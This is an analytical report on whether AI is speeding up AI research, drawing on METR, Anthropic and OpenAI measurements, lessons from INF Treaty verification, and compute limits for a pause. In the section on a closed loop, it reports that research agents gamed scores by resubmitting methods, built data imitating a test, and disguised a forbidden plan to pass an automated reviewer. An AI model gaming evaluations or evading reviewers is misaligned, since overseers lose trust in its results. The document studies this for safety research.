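Most work requires better than a 50% success rate. At 80% reliability, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of only about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 12-hour figure at 50%. Favaro and Clark noted that the trend looks the same at 80%. If so, models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length a little over a year after they reach 50%.

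METR also had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counted only 14 in the range that mattered most for the models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were hacking contests or machine-learning engineering tasks, which labs were already training their models to do. METR could later say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

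METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

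### Code and the people who write it

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably sound, and may be low, because other automatic tools write some of the remaining lines. But it is weak evidence that development is faster. Claude's share would be just as high if engineers spent all the time they saved on checking its work and finished nothing sooner.

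The eightfold rise in code per engineer is closer to a measure of speed, although it counts quantity and, as Anthropic admitted, surely overstates the gain. The timing of the rise is the most persuasive thing about it, and strongly suggests that Claude is the main cause. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster when models began to work alone for longer.

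Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic didn't save four years, though, because it probably wouldn't have given anyone that job.

Even a true eightfold gain in coding would make an engineer's whole job less than eight times faster. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes 80% of an engineer's time and goes 8 times faster, the whole job goes about 3.3 times faster. If coding takes half the time, the job goes about 1.8 times faster, and no gain in coding could more than double the job's speed. The overall gain therefore depends heavily on the share of time spent coding, which Favaro and Clark didn't give.

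In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI at all. The question covered only projects they would have worked on regardless, which sensibly excludes work like the 800 fixes. If AI made part of a person's work eight times faster and left the rest unchanged, that part would have to be about 86% of the work to produce a fourfold gain overall. That seems high for people who also read, attend meetings and decide what to try next.

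Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Such answers were probably even harder to get in the March poll, because respondents had to imagine working without AI. One employee quoted in the June report had not personally written any code for about five months.

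Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds at the everyday work its staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one example, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested the environment settings one at a time until it found the faulty one, and in about two hours finished work that would normally take two or three days.

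A Claude judge counted a session as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. That's a reasonable test for fixing a crashing job, since everyone can see when the crashes stop. It is less reliable for analysis, because both the engineer and the judge could miss a subtle mistake. The mix of tasks also changes over time, but it would have to change enormously to account for a rise of 50 percentage points.

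### Can Claude do research?

Three of Anthropic's measurements concern research more directly. One is the test behind the 52-fold figure that Goldstein misread, in which Claude rewrites a program to make it run faster. The rewritten program must pass the same correctness checks as the original. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

The comparison doesn't show what a person could do with a month, but Claude's advantage is large enough that this hardly matters. The more serious limitation is that few research questions give feedback as quick and unambiguous as this problem does. A computer can time the program and check its output, so Claude can try something, see whether it worked and try again.

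Anthropic's supervision study, published in April 2026, was more open-ended. It asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This stands in for a future problem in alignment, when people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The weak model's own performance set a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set a ceiling. The score was the share of the gap that a method recovered:

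share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, which would take the strong model to 64.6 points. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, which would take it to 79.4.

The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have worked about 80. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, so a lab could easily afford many such projects. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which matters because a method that works only on small models would not help much with the systems people are worried about.

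The remaining test comes closest to measuring judgement. Anthropic reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated something with Claude, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

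The 64% figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher went wrong. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. As a rough estimate from the two results, a model that made every decision would beat the researcher half the time only if the researcher went wrong at about two-thirds of all moments, and good researchers presumably don't go wrong that often. A model that could tell when a researcher was about to go wrong would be very useful, but the test didn't measure that.

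The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, because the models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 moments, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### How much does judgement matter?

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was unimpressed by the June report. He told Scientific American that more code written by AI suggests the technology is helpful, rather than "a great leap", and that progress might or might not speed up. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, posted that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement, but his complaint is about the companies more than the measurements. Giansiracusa's doubt is justified for the 80% figure, but it does not cover the supervision study, in which agents ran a whole project's worth of experiments and wrote code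 only to do so.

Favaro and Clark themselves raised a stronger objection, that choosing which problems to work on may matter most. If so, Claude is a capable assistant but could not drive progress on its own. They conceded that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce that judgement, and gave two replies.

One argument is that major new ideas in AI, like the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is now very good at this. If setting the direction is only 5% of the work, then by Amdahl's law, automating the rest could make research up to 20 times faster, even if Claude never learns to set the direction. This is a good argument for acceleration, but it depends on people being able to direct 20 times as much work without making worse choices.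 Anthropic reported that its staff already had far more new ideas and projects than they could pursue.

Their other reply is that judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. The next-step test gives this some support, but METR's November results give it less. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason, which Newsroom America also described, is that judgement is harder to train. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can check, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice.

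Judgement may matter less when someone has already defined success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open models. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored the results, and one test, which the agents never saw, checked whether improvements carried over to new situations. For all ten faults, models trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better on this hidden test than models without that training.

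The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair to the researchers, as the paper acknowledges, because they had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.

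A more revealing comparison used 60 further runs. Agents started from one of the human ideas in half of them and chose their own direction in the rest. Both groups did about equally well, so Chen and colleagues detected no benefit from human guidance about what to try on these problems. But people had still decided which faults to fix and how to score them, which also took judgement.

Many questions in alignment have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on these questions could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help. If the paper is right, the supervision study and Chen and colleagues' results are least informative about the research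 that a pause would be meant to allow time for.

### The view from OpenAI

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, has published similar measurements, which make it less likely that the June figures were peculiar to one company. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human effort. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because attendance had been falling as people turned to agents.

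Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its compute had grown a great deal over the same period, so agents can't account for all of the increase. People still directed most of the work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of what agents produced.

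In November OpenAI followed this up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

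A doubling in seven months is fast. But agents at OpenAI in the autumn were completing fewer than half of tasks that take two to four hours, even though METR had put the time horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring. The models and the definitions of success were different, but the gap suggests that time horizons overstate what models can do in a real lab, where instructions are vaguer and the code is less familiar. The uneven results also matter because, by Amdahl's law, the work agents do badly takes up a growing share of the remaining time as they take over the easy parts.

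### Is Anthropic actually moving faster?

Most of these measurements cover only parts of the work, and a lab could speed up many parts without producing better models any sooner. METR tried to measure how much faster the models themselves were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

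METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

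METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause.

The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks. News coverage tended to omit this qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR thought the connection between benchmark scores and broader ability was uncertain.

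Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He also notes that anyone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of models that Anthropic had kept internal are included.

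Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal without doubling its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of that report conceded that the pace might already have more than doubled, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

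Twice the progress would imply a much larger gain in what researchers contribute, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) Models improve because labs use more compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. For total progress to double, they must contribute three times as much as before if they used to account for half of it, or 2.5 times as much if they used to account for two-thirds.

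Finding better methods takes labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Tripling the rate with the same compute then takes nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff have informally reported gains of about twelve times.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because staff estimates are one of the weaker kinds of evidence. A tenfold overall speedup is also demanding, because under Amdahl's law no more than a tenth of researchers' former work could still go at human speed. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results, although Anthropic may be ahead. Cotra's estimate is also sensitive to its assumption about labour and compute, on which Whitfill and Wu's two models gave conflicting results. If labour counts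 for 70% instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery takes about five times the labour, not nine.

### How close is a closed loop?

METR did not find recursive self-improvement at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers at the company described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. METR found that the pace of improvement had doubled while people still ran the process. This is close to the scenario Favaro and Clark thought most likely, in which gains compound.

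Anthropic has tested one small piece of the loop. Chen and colleagues mostly had a strong model fix much weaker ones, but they also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early, unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the unfinished model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

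Those two scores are surprisingly close, but they cover only the ten faults in the study. The final score also came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 used to make its improvements. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training. People had designed and mostly trained the successor that Sonnet 5 was correcting, and the experiment improved its behaviour without trying to make it more capable.

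In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted the same method so that chance might give it a higher score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a winning method, but the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection. In a closed loop, an agent that cheated successfully would pass a fault on to the model that trains the next one, and there might be no researcher checking the logs.

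## What do nuclear arms treaties show about a regime for AI?

In its June report, Anthropic cited only one precedent for verifying a pause, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, as evidence that such checks are possible in principle. It also warned that past regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust". The treaty is good evidence that verification is possible, at least for missiles. The warning is only partly right, because negotiators and inspectors did most of the work on the INF Treaty itself within a few years.

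### What the treaty banned

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe. According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, NATO decided in 1979 both to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to seek talks on limiting such weapons.

The eventual treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and never to make, keep or flight-test them again. The ban covered missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads, but not those launched from ships or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains.

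The text also defined how to measure range. For a new ballistic missile, it was the greatest distance the missile had flown in a test, and for a cruise missile, the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. If one missile of a type fell within the banned range, the whole type was banned, so a government couldn't keep a few by claiming they were a short-range version.

### How each side checked the other

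Each country gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with their locations, and updated it every six months. It could keep missiles only at listed sites or in transit between them, and had to complete any move within 25 days. This made checking much easier, because a single SS-20 in the wrong place was a violation, whether or not anyone had counted the others.

Inspectors began by checking the lists against what was at 133 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. Over the next three years they watched the Soviet Union destroy its 1,846 missiles and the United States its 846, often by burning them or cutting them in half. They could also visit current and former sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 851 American inspections of all kinds over 13 years, and 540 by the Soviet Union and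 its successors.

Inspectors could make short-notice visits only to sites that a country had declared, so they had no right to search, for example, a forest they found suspicious. Satellites had to cover the rest of the country, and the treaty barred both sides from interfering with the satellites or hiding missiles from them. At some bases for longer-range mobile missiles, a country had to open the shelter roofs within six hours of a request and leave the missiles on display.

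The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railway cars. Up to 30 American inspectors watched the gates around the clock but could not go inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. They weighed and measured any railway car large enough to hold an SS-20 and used imaging equipment to see the missile in its canister. The length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, helped them tell the missiles apart. They could also look inside an open canister eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules.

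### The breach

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), US intelligence thought Russia had tested the missile to more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the longer tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Each kind of test was legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

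Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it did but denied that it could fly that far. It also accused the United States of violations, saying, for example, that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The treaty had set up a commission to discuss disputes, but it could not impose a ruling. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, 31 years after the treaty took effect.

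Continued inspections might not have stopped Russia, which could have developed a new missile at a site that inspectors had no right to visit. The United States detected the missile but then spent five years failing to get Russia to give it up, and by 2017 Russia had deployed it. A dispute that long would be far too slow for AI, because a lab that cheated could train several generations of models before it ended.

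### Did it take decades?

Formal talks began in late 1981, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty six years later, in December 1987. The talks had stopped for more than a year after the Soviet side walked out. The last part went much faster. The United States proposed a comprehensive verification scheme in March 1987, and its inspectors arrived at the first Soviet missile base 16 months later.

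Clark's forecast for an AI system that can build its own successor runs to the end of 2028. A new negotiation would meet that date if it took 16 months, but not if it took six years.

However, the negotiators of 1987 could build on a lot of earlier work. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 (NTI, *U.S.-Russia Arms Control in Peril*, 2019) had already committed both countries not to interfere with each other's satellites. Getting governments to accept foreign inspectors took even longer. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). They never agreed on a full ban. The Soviet Union did not accept intrusive inspections for intermediate-range missiles, even in principle, until October 1986.

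"Decades" is a fair description of how long the infrastructure took to build, if that includes everything the treaty relied on, but it fits trust less well, because much of the trust came after the treaty. The Moscow Times (2012) quotes a participant who said a generation of officers and defence industry people had "grown up together" while carrying out the treaty. The two governments didn't need much trust to agree to detailed checks, and carrying out the checks helped to build it.

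AI negotiators would inherit the satellites and the experience of writing inspection rules. But they have no agreed list of things to count, and relations between the nuclear powers are poor. New START, the last arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, four months before Anthropic cited the INF Treaty as a model. *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world* (Rodgers and Horschig, 2026) discusses what might replace New START. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) argues that a new treaty should focus on inspections and sharing information, and leave out numerical limits.

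Daley considers a similar bargain for AI, in which the United States and China could both keep developing it but would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would require much less of the two countries than a pause, while still giving them practice at the checks a pause would need.

### How missiles differ from AI models

| | Missiles under the INF Treaty | Frontier AI |
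|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Bases and factories are easy to find; mobile missiles can hide | Large data centres are easy to find; their computations are not visible |
| Purpose | Military | General |
| Parties | Two at signing | Several labs and governments |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Copying | Each missile needs parts and a factory | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
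| Violation | Making, keeping or flight-testing a missile in a fixed range | Nobody has agreed on a definition |
| Reversal | Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up | Inspectors can't be sure that no copy remains |

Favaro and Clark's contrast between training runs and missile silos doesn't fit the treaty they cited, because the SS-20 was a mobile missile that its crews could hide. Negotiators dealt with this by arranging to monitor the bases and factories, which couldn't move.

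Frontier AI is harder to hide for similar reasons. A large training run needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Daley therefore thinks a large run is reasonably visible and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

It is much harder to tell what a data centre is doing than what a missile plant is making. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could go by a 20-centimetre measurement, but nobody can tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers by weighing what leaves it. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) also contrasts AI, which has countless civilian uses, with missiles and landmines.

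Biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets, an example Daley takes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. Negotiations to create one failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, but also over biodefence and export controls. Frontier AI falls somewhere between nuclear and biological weapons, because a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile silo, but what happens inside it is as ambiguous as what happens inside a fermenter.

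Inspectors trying to resolve the ambiguity would also learn things such as which data centres do national security work and how a lab organises its training. Daley worries that this could create a vicious circle, in which a country that fears spying hands over less data, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying, and the rival demands more access. He proposes designing checks that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a country is complying, and letting the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected. The arrangement at Votkinsk was a crude version of this, since the Americans could measure what came out but never saw the production line.

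Private ownership of AI labs is probably less of an obstacle to inspection than it seems. The US government signed the INF Treaty, which let Soviet inspectors stop and weigh large vehicles leaving a plant owned by Hercules, a private company. Governments could put AI labs under similar obligations. The labs would find it much harder to arrange this among themselves, because no lab can compel a rival to admit inspectors.

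The number of parties is a more serious problem. The United States insisted on a two-party treaty that excluded British and French missiles. This made the treaty simpler to negotiate but left every other country free to build the banned weapons. From the mid-2000s Russia complained that neighbours such as China were building them, and Donald Trump cited China's missiles when he announced the American withdrawal. An agreement among today's leading AI labs could face the same problem if a lab outside it started to catch up.

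A violation would also be harder to define. The treaty's limit of 500 kilometres meant the same thing in 2019 as in 1987, but a limit on compute would allow more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, without a new training run. And they could split a run between companies or countries so that each part stayed below the limit and was legal by itself, like each of the alleged Russian tests.

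The biggest difference is that a breach is harder to reverse with AI. A country caught with extra missiles can destroy them in front of inspectors, but a lab can delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and still keep a copy elsewhere. Daley writes that a regime which detects a forbidden run only after the model has been copied "provides information, not a warning". Six-monthly updates like those in the INF Treaty would therefore be far too slow, because a lab could start and finish a run between updates.

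The United States and the Soviet Union kept their intercontinental missiles under the INF Treaty, so neither was left at the other's mercy. Daley points out that some arms control agreements rest partly on this kind of mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might instead end in one side's lasting dominance. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, likewise attribute the rapid growth of American and Chinese investment to AI's potential to amplify a state's power. If they are right, a pause would require both countries to give up much more than the INF Treaty did.

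### Test bans as a precedent

Nuclear test bans are in one way a closer precedent than the INF Treaty, because a pause would stop an activity without requiring anyone to destroy what they already had. In 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases, so the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which both continued. An AI agreement could also start by covering only the largest training runs at known data centres, but labs would then have a strong incentive to shift their effort to whatever it left out.

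Better instruments alone would not have settled the dispute over a full test ban. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents argued that even a remote chance of this was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters replied that hiding a test this way would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. The science narrowed the disagreement, but governments still had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept. Advocates of an AI pause should expect the same argument about small or scattered training runs.

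Still, scientists can start work on verification before governments agree. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty had not entered into force when NTI reviewed it in 2019. Daley wants labs, chip makers and government agencies to run similar joint tests for AI in short cycles, starting with unofficial exercises if necessary. Anthropic's promise to help build verification systems would fit this approach.

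### Should the labs go first?

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), who specialise in nuclear and biological weapons, argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier labs can alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can write regulations. A lab's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Their article, published in Arms Control Today in July, therefore calls on companies, governments and security experts to shape the technology together, before today's choices limit what they can do later. The INF Treaty, by contrast, dealt with missiles that armies had already deployed.

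*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026) grew out of a conference of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, which opened the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Berke, Herzog and colleagues call AI companies "geopolitical actors" in the paper. They want developers to assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to acquire, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.

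In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge the weakness of relying on AI companies, which usually learn of serious risks well before governments but have often stopped short of restricting commercially valuable models. They propose a standing forum in which developers and outside experts would decide together which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, is more suspicious of the industry and complains that AI companies do not answer to existing arms control regimes.

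Labs could start work on such a forum now, without a treaty. But the Asilomar principles are about nuclear and biological risks, and much of their guidance for developers concerns the release of models. Recursive self-improvement could happen inside a lab, with a model that is never released. The forum would be more useful for a pause if its members also examined unreleased models and how labs use them in their own research. They could then help decide what should trigger a pause, which Favaro and Clark left open.

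## How could anyone check that AI development had stopped?

Missile inspectors could count missiles, but anyone drafting a pause in AI development would have to decide what inspectors should check. The three main candidates are the size of a single training run, the total compute a developer uses, and the use of AI systems to do AI research. The choice matters because a lab could obey a limit on one of these and keep improving its models another way.

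### What should a pause limit?

The easiest rule to write is a limit on the size of a single training run. Developers measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, so an agreement could ban any run above, say, 10²⁷ operations. But this would not restrict most of a lab's development work, because the large final runs use only a small part of its computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of this went on the final training runs of models it released. At two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released.

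Self-improvement could make substantial progress through small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 techniques that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and a Chinese lab's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, Nvidia chips used in the field as a unit of computing power. The inventors of the Transformer trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight older chips, and a single H100 could repeat the work in little more than a day. Chen and colleagues' agents needed even less computing power for each method they tried.

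These figures understate how much compute research takes. Barnett counted only the experiments that inventors published, which leaves out most of the failures, and did not cover closed labs like Anthropic and OpenAI. Many ideas that work in a small experiment also fail in a large one, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out, so researchers need big clusters of chips to learn which ideas to keep. Even if a model designs its successor, producing that successor still takes a full training run. A limit on large runs would therefore block the last step in each round of self-improvement. But labs could still collect better methods, and enough of those might let a lab train the successor without breaking the limit.

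A cap on total compute would cover the experiments too. An agreement could give each developer a monthly budget of operations, or limit the chips it may own. If half of all new methods need only eight chips, the cap would have to be very tight to slow research. But developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers, so a cap that tight would also cut off the public's access to AI, unless inspectors could tell the two uses apart.

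A ban on automated AI research would most directly address the concern in the June report. It is also the hardest of these rules to check, because a model improving its developer's training code does much the same computation as one repairing a customer's website. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research.

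Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Barnett works there too, so much of the technical literature comes from people who favour a halt. The draft combines all three kinds of limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s' worth of connected chips outside monitored sites. It would also outlaw research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable.

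The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict. It would forbid training DeepSeek-V3 again, a model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that anyone can already download. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft with other proposals, three of which also ban training above a set limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations and the other two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's limit.

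### Why inspectors would count chips

Most proposals would monitor compute because chips are the only ingredient of AI that takes up much space, while research ideas can fit on a memory stick. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that more compute lets researchers test more ideas as well as train bigger models. Very few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three companies supply the fast memory the chips need.

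Suppose an agreement bans runs of 10²⁷ operations and a lab wants to do one in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can in theory do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones.

operations per chip = 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹

chips needed = 10²⁷ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 320,000

The run would draw about 450 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized gas-fired power station, if each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. It would cost between $1 billion and $2.1 billion at Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

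The number of chips needed depends on how efficiently they are used and how long the run lasts. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies got only 15% to 35% of the theoretical maximum out of their chips in the main stage of training. At 20%, the run would need about 650,000 chips. A lab could use fewer chips if it took longer. A year-long run would need about 80,000 chips and 110 megawatts, and a run on 10,000 chips would take almost eight years.

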